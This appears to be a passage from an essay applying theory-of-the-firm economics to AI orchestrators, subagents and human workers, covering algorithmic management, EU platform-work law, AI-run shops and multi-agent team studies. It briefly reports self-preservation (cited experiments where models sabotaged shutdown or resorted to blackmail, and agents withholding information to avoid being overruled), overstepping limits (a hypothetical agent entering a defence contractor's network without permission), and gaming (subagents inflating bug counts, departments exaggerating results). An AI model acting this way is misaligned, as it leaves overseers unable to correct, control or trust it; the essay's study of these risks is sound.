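This is $77.60 if *E* is 0.2, but only $72.50 if *E* is 0.5, even before she counts the cost of her extra work.

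AI agents may not respond this way. An ordinary coding subagent probably won't work less hard just because the orchestrator might reject its code. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the more worrying possibility that an agent with its own goals may have a reason to withhold the information people need to overrule it or switch it off.

The right to overrule is also worth less if using it is expensive. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without approval and the boss can reverse the decision later at a cost. If undoing a finished piece of the app costs $300, the company will overrule a choice that would lose it $1,000 but accept one that would lose it $50, so the orchestrator has the final say over small decisions.

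Real authority alone can't be the test for absorption, though, because absorption depends on who decides how the other agent itself works. If the orchestrator can't judge the security tester's findings, it has to accept them, so the tester has real authority over which bugs get fixed. But the tester hasn't absorbed the orchestrator, just as a doctor hasn't absorbed a patient who follows the doctor's advice.

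Power over another agent can come from controlling its access to something it needs. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, Rajan and Zingales (1998) argue that regulating access to a critical resource, such as a valuable machine or idea, can work better than sharing out ownership because it gives people a stronger reason to specialise. An owner has power over an asset whatever she does with it, while someone who only has access gains power by learning to use it well. Rajan and Zingales (2001) define an organisation as a critical resource plus the people and other resources that depend on working with it. This organisation may be larger or smaller than the legal firm.

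For an AI specialist, the critical resource may be customers. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, point out that an orchestrator can decide which tool gets each request, how to rank the alternatives, and when to use its own version instead. A specialist can connect through an open protocol and still depend on the orchestrator for all its work. If the specialist spends money adapting to one orchestrator's ranking system, it has made a relationship-specific investment and is open to hold-up.

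### A test with four questions

None of these economists wrote a test for the absorption of AI agents, but their theories can be combined into one:

1. Who decides in cases that the orders don't cover?
2. Who can alter or stop the agent?
3. What does the agent, or its owner, keep on leaving?
4. What could it earn elsewhere?

The first two questions are about who has control now, and the other two are about how easily the agent's owner could take it back. An orchestrator has absorbed an agent if it decides the open cases, can alter or stop the agent, and would keep this control in a dispute. If the orchestrator has control but the owner could withdraw the agent immediately at little cost, the agent is on loan. If the owner has no alternative to the orchestrator but still makes its own decisions, the agent is dependent but not absorbed.

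The first question takes care to answer because smooth cooperation reveals little about who is in charge. In Aghion and Tirole's model, formal authority matters only when both sides know enough to have a preference, which happens with probability *Ee*. With the earlier figures, that is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, or 16 of every 100 open cases. If the two sides prefer the same option in half of these, only eight cases show whose choice prevails. A company should look for disagreements in its records or create some in a trial.

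A trial is also the best way to answer the second question, because a contract can give someone the right to stop an agent without ensuring that it stops. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and a Claude model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Those experiments used older models in artificial situations, but the results are a good reason to try stopping the agent during the trial.

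The last two questions also affect the first, because people who have a lot to lose are more obedient. Dessein describes a model by Eric Van den Steen in which moving an asset from a worker to a boss makes the worker lose more if he is fired. The boss also loses less by firing him, which makes the threat of firing more believable.

Suppose the testing firm makes $10,000 a month through the orchestrator and could make $2,000 without it. The firm should accept any instruction that costs it less than $8,000 a month. But if replacing the firm would cost the orchestrator $9,000 a month, the firm can make demands too, and the result will depend on how the two bargain.

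### Four agents

| Question | Subagent with the same weights | Tester paid per task | Tester whose memory and customers sit with the orchestrator | Open-weight model that the company has tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides open cases? | The orchestrator, within the company's limits | The testing firm | Mostly the orchestrator | The orchestrator or the company |
| Who can alter or stop it? | The orchestrator, but only the developer can retrain it | The testing firm | The orchestrator and the firm, each in part | The company, including its weights |
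| What leaves with it? | Nothing | Its setup, memory and customers | Its setup | Nothing |
| What could it earn elsewhere? | Nothing | About as much as now | Much less | Nothing, unless the company rents it out |
| Result | Absorbed | Separate | Absorbed if the firm usually gives way | Absorbed |

The subagent with the same weights is the clearest case of absorption because the orchestrator can instruct and stop it, not because they share weights. The answers would be nearly identical if the orchestrator kept that power but gave the job to a cheaper model from another developer. The testing firm's agent, meanwhile, might run on the same model as the orchestrator and still be separate. Even over its own subagent, the orchestrator's control is limited, since in a system like Claude Code it can't grant the subagent new permissions.

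The tester that charges per task is separate from the orchestrator even if it follows every order exactly, because its firm chooses the model, keeps the notes and can refuse the next job. Much more detailed orders would leave fewer cases open, which could make control of those cases less valuable, but the firm would still decide them.

The third case is the hardest. Suppose the clinics deal only with the orchestrator, which sends all their security work to the tester and stores its notes. Formally, nothing has changed since the firm was charging per task, and the firm still owns the agent. But if the firm left, it would have to find new customers and relearn every codebase. The orchestrator has absorbed the tester if it uses this position to settle the open cases, for example by choosing the model or deciding how long to keep patient data. If the orchestrator only demands lower prices, it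 has bargaining power over the firm but not control of the agent.

The firm could protect itself with a right to export its agent's memory or with a few direct customers. Either would improve its position in a dispute, even if it never left.

For the fourth case, suppose the company downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) and trains it further on the company's bug reports. Hadfield and Koh note that users can modify such models as they wish. The developer can't alter or withdraw the company's copy, so the absorption is more complete than in the first case. But the model keeps most of the habits it learned from the developer, and these will determine what it does in some situations that nobody foresees. The company may also rent its servers from someone who could switch them off.

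The model is inside the boundary only because the company holds and runs the tuned copy. If the testing firm had tuned the same open-weight model and sold tests by the task, its agent would be as separate as any other contracted agent.

### Part of the orchestrator, or only its property?

A critic could accept these results and still deny that the orchestrator has grown. A carpenter has complete control over her hammer, but few people would call it part of her. The control-based view in the first section puts the hammer inside her boundary, just as it puts the borrowed shell inside the hermit crab's. The critic would reply that this view mistakes something an agent has for part of the agent.

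Whether an orchestrator has absorbed another agent depends on what the orchestrator was to begin with. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI's character, mentions a list of six candidates for an AI's self: the weights, a single instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, or the model together with the system around it.

If the orchestrator is its weights, a subagent that runs on the same model was never separate from it, and neither was a competitor's agent on that model. Absorption is then either automatic or impossible, regardless of who controls the agents. If the orchestrator is a single instance, it can't absorb a subagent just by directing it, because the two have separate conversations. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) emphasises this lack of integration. In Spike Jonze's film *Her*, the AI Samantha knows how many other conversations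 she is having, whereas an instance of a present-day chat model doesn't know how many other instances are running.

Only the last candidate, the model together with the system around it, fits the idea that an orchestrator grows by gaining control. If the orchestrator's files and tools are part of it, an agent whose memory, instructions and off switch it controls could be too.

Software agents can merge more literally than people can. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* describes an AI instance as a combination of a program and the text of the conversation so far. People can copy, cut and recombine both. The orchestrator could load the tester's entire history into its own conversation and carry on from there, leaving no second agent to direct. However, it would gain the tester's skill only if that skill were in the text rather than in specially trained weights.

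The critic seems to be right about the orchestrator as a decision-maker, while the control-based view seems to be right about the organisation it runs. Control is enough to bring an agent into the organisation, but to become part of the same decision-maker, the agent would also have to share the orchestrator's information and goals. If the connection failed in the middle of a job, an agent that shared those goals would try to finish the job as the orchestrator would have wanted, while one that was merely under its control might stop, or keep following its last instruction even after that instruction no longer made sense.

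In *How to Count AIs*, law and philosophy scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who accepts Claude's offer to speed up her home internet. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a GPT model and sends out a group of small Qwen models, and at least one of these AIs gets into a defence contractor's network without permission. They argue that the useful unit for counting the AI actors involved is a stable group with coherent goals, whatever models it contains, because the threat of a penalty can deter such a group.

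They expect these groups to form if the law lets AIs run "A-corps", companies that people own and AIs manage. An A-corp would hold its own money and computing power. The managing AI would have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since others might waste or steal the assets. A-corps that shared control with the wrong AIs would run out of resources and disappear.

The argument is plausible for whoever holds the main keys, but it depends on strong competition, and the effect may take a long time. Arbel and colleagues accept that lower-level AIs may have different goals if they have little power. That seems right, since an accounts department is still part of its company when an accountant wants something the directors don't. So an orchestrator can absorb an agent whose goals conflict with its own, but absorbing it is less useful.

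One reason is that absorption can make an agent less open. Suppose, in Aghion and Tirole's model, that a subordinate would find his favourite project 70% of the time, and that the boss's favourite is worth half as much to him as his own. If he helps her become better informed, she will more often choose the project herself, so he is better off keeping quiet. An independent agent doesn't have this problem, because nobody can overrule him and he can use the boss's information when he has found nothing himself. The result can reverse when their goals are close. A testing agent that prefers its own methods might therefore tell the orchestrator less after absorption.

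The orchestrator also can't always resolve a conflict by averaging the goals. Suppose two subagents each have the goal of getting as much computing time as possible. A weighted average of their goals is highest when all the time goes to the subagent with the larger weight. If the weights are equal, every split gives the same average. The orchestrator needs a rule, such as fixed budgets or taking turns. Organisations usually use rules like these when their members want different things.

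### Who answers for the result?

Control over an agent and responsibility for its work can belong to different parties. Hydari and Muzaffar distinguish the interface boundary, where users make requests and software routes the work, from the accountability boundary, where the evidence, review, signature and responsibility are. In the audit example from the previous section, an orchestrator could move the interface boundary by taking over every conversation with the firm's clients, but the accountant who signs the opinion would still be responsible for it.

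*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation to include transferring responsibility and accountability as well as authority. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, a digital certificate would mark the boundary. The managing AI could give one copy of itself a token to inspect network settings, give another a token to spend up to $100, and let an outside model view the settings but change nothing. The law would treat any action under a valid token as the A-corp's own, and the A-corp couldn't blame a subagent for exceeding its role. An outside model acting under such a token would bind the A-corp just as a subagent would, even if the A-corp controlled nothing else about it.

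Hydari and Muzaffar are right to treat accountability as a separate boundary, because a company may need an independent person to answer for work the company otherwise controls. But the separation is dangerous when one party makes a risky decision and another pays for it. Suppose the orchestrator controls the tester, but the testing firm still signs the reports and pays for any harm. Skipping a slow check saves the orchestrator's company $500 and adds $2,000 to the expected cost of a leak of patient records. If the testing firm bears the whole cost, the orchestrator's company gains from skipping the check. If the orchestrator's company had to bear half, its expected cost would rise by $1,000, and it would want the check done.

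## Can an AI orchestrator absorb human workers?

An orchestrator can't copy, retrain or own a person, but it can give her instructions. Coase thought that taking instructions made someone part of a firm. To check his definition against real firms, he turned to the legal relation then called "master and servant". According to a textbook he quoted, a master has the right to tell a servant when to work, what to do and how to do it. An independent contractor owes only the agreed result and organises the work himself. The distinction depends on how much freedom the worker has, not on how he is paid.

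The freelance designer of the booking app is a contractor by this test, because she gets a brief and decides how to draw the screens. If the orchestrator set her hours and corrected each sketch as she drew it, she would look more like a servant. Even a servant's obedience has limits. Coase remarked in a footnote that a contract with no limits on the employer's orders would be voluntary slavery, and that the law wouldn't enforce it.

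### A wage for a range of tasks

Herbert Simon turned this idea into a model in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951). A worker and an employer agree on a wage and on a range of tasks that the worker will accept. The employer picks a task from the range later, once he knows what he needs. The alternative is a sales contract, which fixes both the task and the price at the start.

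Suppose the company will need the designer for one day next week to redraw either the patients' screens or the receptionists' screens, with each equally likely. Redrawing the set it needs will be worth $500 to the company, and redrawing the other set will be worth $200. The designer would want at least $200 for a day on the patients' screens and at least $240 for a day on the receptionists' screens.

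If they settle on the patients' screens now, the work is worth (500 + 200)/2 = $350 to the company on average and costs the designer $200, so their combined gain is $150. If the company can choose next week, the work is always worth $500 and costs the designer $220 on average, so their combined gain is $280. At a wage of $340, the company gains $160 and the designer gains $120 on average. They couldn't both do as well under the sales contract.

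The employment contract is the better choice here, as Coase would have expected, but it works badly if it lets the company choose from too wide a range of tasks. Suppose it also included an all-night shift that would be worth $510 to the company but cost the designer $600. The company would choose the night shift to gain an extra $10, because the wage is the same whatever it chooses. The designer should therefore keep night shifts out of the contract or ask for a much higher wage. Simon saw that an employer might also hold back voluntarily to keep a worker who could leave, and that a worker who trusts the employer to do so may accept less pay.

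An employer's right to choose a worker's tasks after the contract is signed becomes more valuable when software makes the choices. A human manager might change a worker's tasks twice a day, but an orchestrator can change them every minute. It can also assign any task the contract allows. Many limits on what a boss may ask are unwritten customs, and a program that checks only the contract may ignore them.

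### Forty years of software managers

Software directed shop staff long before language models existed. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies ran hundreds of American shops from a small head office in Utah. A shop's manager typed details of the day into a computer, which forecast hourly sales and worked out how much dough to mix and when to bake it. As the day went on, the program compared sales with the forecast and changed its advice, and it might suggest handing out free samples if trade was slow. Other programs planned staff hours and helped to assess job applicants.

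The system copied the way the founder, Debbi Fields, had run her first shop. In Simon's terms, she was choosing her managers' tasks from a distance. The software gave her more control over the shops but had no authority of its own, because it only applied rules that people at head office had written. An orchestrator built on a language model can write new instructions as it works, so it can have authority that the Mrs. Fields system lacked.

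This practice is usually called algorithmic management. According to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines it as using software to automate, fully or partly, tasks that managers used to do, such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. About 90% of the American managers said their firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79% on average in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions, though many worried that it was unclear who was accountable for mistakes.

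Workers who get their jobs through apps report more serious problems. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe a survey of platform workers in Texas by their organisation, Human Rights Watch. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Roughly one in seven respondents had therefore lost access to work and then been cleared. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower.

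Drivers in a dozen countries also told Human Rights Watch that they accepted rides they thought unsafe, because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. These apps did not have to give orders, because workers who need the next job will do what protects their ratings.

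Many platform workers have a worse bargain than the one Simon described, because they accept a range of tasks without the guaranteed wage his worker receives in return. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage.

### AI agents with human staff

The best-documented case of an AI agent managing people is Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and an instruction to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours. It also posted job listings and held phone interviews, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Gig workers fitted out the shop, and two full-time employees then ran it. Each of the lab's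 businesses uses a lead agent with subagents for procurement, customer messages and logistics (Fortune, 2026), so Luna is an orchestrator in the sense used here.

Andon Labs, not Luna, is the legal employer and guarantees the workers' pay, but Luna makes most of the daily decisions. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, lists staff schedules among the things Luna changed without human approval, and mentions a "Board" to which it takes problems it can't solve. An agent's own account of its independence is weak evidence, but other reports also describe Luna as running the shop day to day. SFist (2026) reported that Luna had failed to schedule any staff for opening day.

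*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissing an employee, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Newspapers described this in August 2026 as Luna firing someone. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and for months it only issued warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal after Andon Labs eventually told it to look up the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit.

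So Luna had real authority over the employee's working day, while the lab kept formal authority over the employee's job. The lab probably had more than formal authority, since a manager who hears the owner ask whether someone is "still a good fit" can guess the expected answer. Lukas Petersson, one of the lab's founders, said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. This is a single case at a company that wanted to study its agent and protect its staff, so it's a poor guide to how a business under pressure to cut costs would behave. Luna was still running the shop in December, on a newer model, according to KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026).

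Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. Mona advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. It was worse at ordering food. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, recounts that Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven. The staff pointed out that they would probably explode. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Mona could order anything, but the baristas had the final say on how to use the eggs because they knew what the kitchen could do.

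People can also work for agents one errand at a time. RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, lets people list their skills and hourly rates so that AI agents can book them. These workers are presumably contractors. An AI agent generally can't be a party to a contract, so the customer is whoever runs the agent. A worker who has dealt only with the agent may find it hard to learn who that is.

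### Who counts as an employee?

To decide whether a worker is an employee, courts still start with how much control the hiring business has over the work, though they usually weigh other facts, such as who supplies the tools and whether the worker has other customers. California goes further and presumes that a worker is an employee. To rebut this, the business generally has to show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual line of business, and has an independent trade.

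Courts can treat ratings as a form of control. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court decided that Uber's drivers were not independent contractors but "workers", a British legal category with a right to the minimum wage and paid holidays. Uber set the fares, penalised drivers who turned down too many trips, and used passengers' ratings to decide who could keep driving. The court gave more weight to these facts than to a written contract that described the drivers as independent.

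The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, usually called the Platform Work Directive, takes a similar approach. Around 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and the European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five as self-employed. Under the directive, the law presumes that a person is an employee of the platform if there are "facts indicating direction and control", unless the platform proves otherwise.

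The Platform Work Directive's presumption of employment has limits. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* explains that earlier drafts contained a single presumption for the whole EU, but the final text requires each country to create one that fits its own idea of employment. The same driver could therefore be an employee in one country and self-employed in another. The law firm Ogletree adds that the presumption doesn't apply in tax, social security or criminal proceedings.

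The directive also requires platforms to tell people how automated systems monitor and judge them, and bans platforms from processing data about people's emotional or psychological state. Workers can contest important decisions and have a person review them. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Regulators can already punish automated dismissals under other laws, and in August 2026 the Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million over them.

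Andon Labs' handling of the late employee would probably satisfy the rule about dismissals, because people looked at the case before acting. But the rule may achieve little if a busy reviewer approves most recommendations without reading them.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026): Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia met some of the requirements. The day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft law. Unions fear that some governments will use the occasion to weaken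 existing protections, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026).

Countries that miss the deadline may have to pay fines. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a different directive, on whistle-blowers.

Even a strong presumption of employment can leave unclear who the employer is. In German food delivery, some riders work for subcontractors instead of the platform whose app organises their work. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a proposal from the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, to make platforms employ their riders directly. The proposal makes sense because it would place the employer's duties on the company that gives the instructions. A company with an orchestrator could create the same split between who employs and who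 instructs by hiring its designer through an agency.

The directive applies only to people and companies that use automated systems to organise paid work for customers. A business that sells design work to hundreds of clients and uses an orchestrator to assign the jobs to freelancers is probably a platform, but a company that uses one to get its own booking app designed probably isn't. In either case, any legal duties would fall on the company using the orchestrator.

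### The designer under three arrangements

Suppose the designer takes one small job drawing six icons for a fixed fee. The orchestrator can reject the icons if they don't match the brief, but she chooses her tools, her hours and everything else the brief leaves open. If she never hears from the orchestrator again, she has lost one of her many customers. She is outside the orchestrator's boundary, and she would count as a contractor under nearly any legal test.

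Suppose she works for the orchestrator every week, earning $1,500 a month from it and $2,500 from other clients. She gradually learns how the clinics like their screens, which makes her expensive to replace. If the orchestrator tries to dictate her methods, she can refuse and risk losing $1,500 a month until she finds more work. She is still separate from the orchestrator, even though the relationship may last for years.

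The answer changes for part of the designer's time if she agrees to be on call two afternoons a week and do whatever design work comes up. This is Simon's employment contract on a small scale. The orchestrator decides the open cases on those afternoons and she decides them during the rest of the week, so a firm's boundary can evidently divide one person's working week.

In the third arrangement, all $4,000 of her monthly income comes through the orchestrator. It sends her jobs according to a rating that only it can see in full, and she has to use its drawing tool, which suggests each next step and records how long she takes. She is allowed to decline a job, but her rating falls if she does. The orchestrator has power over her because it controls her access to every customer, even though it owns nothing of hers.

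Under the incorporation test, the orchestrator has absorbed her work if it uses this power to decide how she does it. Even if her contract calls her a freelancer, a court looking at the facts could well find that she is an employee of the company behind the orchestrator. If the orchestrator only uses its position to lower her fees, she depends on it but has not been absorbed. In practice, low ratings probably both control how she works and lower her fees.

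The orchestrator controls the designer's work for as long as she stays, but it hasn't absorbed her the way it could absorb the security tester's agent. It can't open her memory, start a second copy of her or stop her from working for somebody else next month.

### What the right to leave is worth

People keep their skills when they leave a firm because much of what they know is hard to write down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig include this in a property-rights model in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). In one example, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers, each of whom knows her own neighbourhood's tastes.

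As with the test rig, a manager has more reason to learn if she owns the café, because she could then use her knowledge without headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that she should own the café too, as long as nobody else can have that knowledge.

AI weakens this argument if it can turn what the designer knows into data. Some systems learn from transcripts, sensors and even where experts look. In the third arrangement, the drawing tool records every draft and correction. After a year, the company might be able to give those records to a subagent and get most of her judgement about clinics' screens without her. She would then no longer be the only one with that skill when she left.

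Some evidence suggests that software can pass on skills in this way. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied the introduction of an AI assistant, trained on a company's past conversations, among 5,172 customer-support workers. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced workers improved the most, while the best workers became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. This fits the idea that the assistant spread the best workers' methods to everyone else. But the assistant helped people who still did the job, so the study doesn't show that the company could have managed without them.

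A skill also protects its owner very little if nobody else wants it. The designer's knowledge of the orchestrator's own drawing tool is a relationship-specific investment that is worth nothing elsewhere, and so is her rating. A worker also has to be able to afford a gap between jobs. More than half of the French delivery workers had gone a whole day without a proper meal in the past year because they couldn't afford one, so their right to quit can't have given them much bargaining power.

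Suppose the designer would need six months to build a reputation somewhere else and would earn half her usual $4,000 a month until then. Leaving would cost her $12,000, so she would put up with any demands that together cost her less. If she could take her rating and portfolio with her, or if her own AI agent could find her new clients, the gap might last only one month. Leaving would then cost her $2,000, and the orchestrator would have to treat her much more like the freelancer described in her contract.

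## What limits the size of an organisation of AI agents?

Under Coase's rule, a firm stops growing when directing one more job internally costs as much as buying it on the market. This limits the firm's size only if directing work gets harder as the firm grows, and Coase said fairly little about why it should. Later economists found several reasons, but most involve human weaknesses that AI agents may not share.

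### Why human firms stop growing

A manager with five staff can read everything they write. With fifty, she has to rely on summaries, and if she hires other managers to help, somebody has to manage them too.

In 1967 Oliver Williamson modelled how bosses lose control as firms add levels of management. Suppose each level of a firm carries out 90% of what the level above intends. If one boss directs ten managers and each manager directs ten workers, the workers do 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of what the boss wants. If each worker can do one unit of work, the firm pays 111 people for 81 units of useful work, or 1.37 people per unit. With one more level, it pays 1,111 people for 729 units, or 1.52 per unit. The larger firm needs about 11% more staff per unit of useful work, unless its size brings some other saving.

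Information also gets lost as it moves up an organisation. Short reports have to leave things out, but people also slant their reports to protect their jobs or win bigger budgets, and each level of managers can add its own slant.

Incentives also get weaker as a firm grows. The owner of a small shop keeps every dollar she saves, while a department head in a large company may get only a small bonus, partly because it's hard to tell how much of the profit came from his work.

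Staff can also gain by lobbying whoever decides on pay, projects and promotions. In the late 1980s Paul Milgrom and John Roberts pointed out that this wastes time and can lead to bad decisions, so a firm may do better to limit its managers' discretion. For example, if an airline lets cabin crew choose their routes in order of seniority, nobody gains by lobbying a manager for the best routes.

### Why can't a big firm leave its parts alone?

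Grossman and Hart asked why firms don't keep merging until only one is left, if a new owner can leave each part alone and step in only when that would help. Williamson called this policy selective intervention, and in 1985 he also asked why it doesn't work.

Grossman and Hart answered that an owner can't promise to use residual rights only when it is beneficial. Williamson also pointed to a promise that nobody can enforce, but he looked more closely at how each side would get around it.

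Suppose the company that ordered the booking app buys the testing firm and promises its manager all the profit from testing, as if he still owned the firm. The company now sets the price of each test, the rent for the servers and the division's share of head-office costs, so it can shrink his profit without openly breaking its promise. The manager can also cheat, because he no longer owns the servers. He can raise this year's profit by skipping maintenance and leave the company to pay for repairs. The company will probably respond by watching him more closely and tying less of his pay to profit.

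Suppose the manager could save $1,000 a month through extra effort that he would make for $600. As an owner he keeps the whole saving, so he makes the effort and gains $400. As an employee who expects to keep only half, or $500, he doesn't. If the company's useful interventions are worth $300 a month, the merger leaves the two sides $100 a month worse off in total.

Williamson also thought that managers who can intervene tend to do it too often, and that firms forgive an inside supplier's failures more easily than an outsider's.

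### Which of these limits apply to AI?

Hadfield and Koh think the obstacles to unlimited growth seem "intrinsic" to humans but not to AI. Artificial agents are easy to copy and can exchange information almost instantly. Most people dislike work, but a designer can in principle give an agent a reward function that prevents shirking, so nobody has to monitor its effort. Size may also bring new advantages, because agents produce training data as they work, and more data can make all of them better. Hadfield and Koh conclude that if AI agents do coordinate better than people, the structure of whole industries will change.

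Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) takes the idea much further. He imagines a Google staffed and managed entirely by AIs that can do basically anything a person can. Copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers. These copies review every change to the code and answer every customer, and a central "mega-Sundar" absorbs what they learn. Patel is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

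Managers' attention is probably the limit that weakens most, because an AI manager, unlike a person, can add working hours by running more copies of itself on more computers. Each copy still has a limited context window and has only the information it has read. The copies share the manager's judgement, but someone has to combine what each has learned about the firm.

Honest copies of an agent would have no career to protect, so their reports should be less slanted, but the copies would still have to shorten those reports. If each level in Williamson's model carried out 99% of what the level above intended, instead of 90%, adding a level would raise the staff needed per unit of work by about 1% instead of 11%. The firm could then grow much larger, but its size would still be limited.

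AI also changes the incentive problem. A subagent doesn't need a share of the profit to work hard, but it may work hard at the wrong thing because its reward function leaves out things that matter.

Lobbying could disappear among copies that have no budgets of their own. But Patel suggests that an automated firm might give more money and computing power to departments that perform well. A department that wanted more computing power would then have a reason to exaggerate its results.

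Williamson's explanation of why selective intervention fails therefore applies less well to software. If the company buys the tester's agent with its weights, memory and instructions, it can run the agent exactly as before. Losing a share of the profit won't make the agent skimp on maintenance, though it might make the people who improve the agent do so.

However, the orchestrator still has to know when stepping in would help. Suppose stepping in would gain $100 in each of 10 cases out of 100 and lose $50 in each of the other 90. An orchestrator that judges 80% of cases correctly steps in on 8 of the helpful ones and gains $800, but it also steps in on 18 of the harmful ones and loses $900. It would need to judge about 82% of cases correctly to break even, and it has to judge them from the tester's summaries.

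### Why planning needs an outside measure

Patel asks why an automated firm that can copy any worker it needs would ever pay another firm. He expects firms to become much larger, but he doesn't think that one firm must take over everything. His reason comes from Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*.

Large firms plan internally, which Branwen points out is hard to reconcile with some free-market defenders' argument that nobody can plan a complex economy without markets. He adds that better computers and data keep increasing the size of the problems planners can solve. He suggests thinking of optimisation as happening on several levels. A fast inner process does most of the optimising, and a slower outer one checks the results. A firm's managers can plan in detail all year, but its profits and losses determine whether it survives. In Patel's words, internal planning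 needs an outer "loss function", the machine-learning term for the score that training tries to reduce.

For example, the orchestrator might judge its testing subagents by how many bugs they report. The subagents could score well by reporting hundreds of trivial bugs, and the orchestrator's figures would improve every month. The orchestrator might discover the mistake only when clinics cancelled their subscriptions.

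The argument is convincing against a single firm that runs everything, because such a firm would have no rivals to lose customers to, but it is weaker against a very large firm whose customers can go elsewhere. Even that firm loses some useful information when it absorbs a supplier, because the orchestrator no longer sees what an outsider would charge for the same work. It could recover some of this information by occasionally buying the same work from outside and comparing the results.

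Someone also has to act on the outside measure. Patel expects conflicts of interest to disappear inside an automated firm but to get worse between its AI managers and its shareholders, because the managers would know almost everything about the firm while the shareholders would know no more than they do today.

### When do several agents beat one?

Experiments with existing agents can show how well agents coordinate now, though they can't settle what Patel's future firms would be like. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team: one with an orchestrator, one whose agents debated as equals, one that combined the two, and one whose agents never communicated. The researchers, who work mostly at Google, used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first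 version of the paper, described in *Google researchers unlock some truths about getting AI agents to actually work* (Kahn, 2025), had 180 experiments on four sets of tasks. A later version has 260 experiments on six.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with an orchestrator | Change with the best kind of team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +80.8% |
| Finding facts on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
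| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −2.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −39.1% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, using a team made almost no difference (−0.3%).

Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. Planning in Minecraft, a building game, suits a team less well because most steps have to happen in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe, which takes a single step, and another check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

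Teams of agents rarely improved on a single agent that already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues consider this their most reliable result, but some of it may be a statistical artefact. They measured each success rate on only 20 to 100 tasks, and if a single agent scored well by luck, any team would look worse by comparison.

Each team also had the same total budget as the single agent, so each member had less for its own reasoning. This is a fair way to compare efficiency, but an owner with a larger budget might still get better results from a larger team. The number of turns (steps of reasoning and response) rose faster than team size. It grew roughly with the number of agents to the power of 1.72, so doubling a large team would multiply the turns by about 3.3. This estimate comes from small teams and may not hold for hundreds of agents. In a separate test with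 up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with an orchestrator gained little beyond five.

A team should also have to beat the simpler method of running one model several times and taking the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and found that teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average than baselines that used repeated answers or a matched budget. In one of the studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A debate between five agents raised this to 71.5%, but a vote on their five answers before any debate was right 74.7% of the time.

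He also proves that if every agent has the same evidence, no conversation between them can add information about the right answer, because anything they write comes from that evidence or from chance. The conversation may still help by making the agents think longer, but one agent can do that alone.

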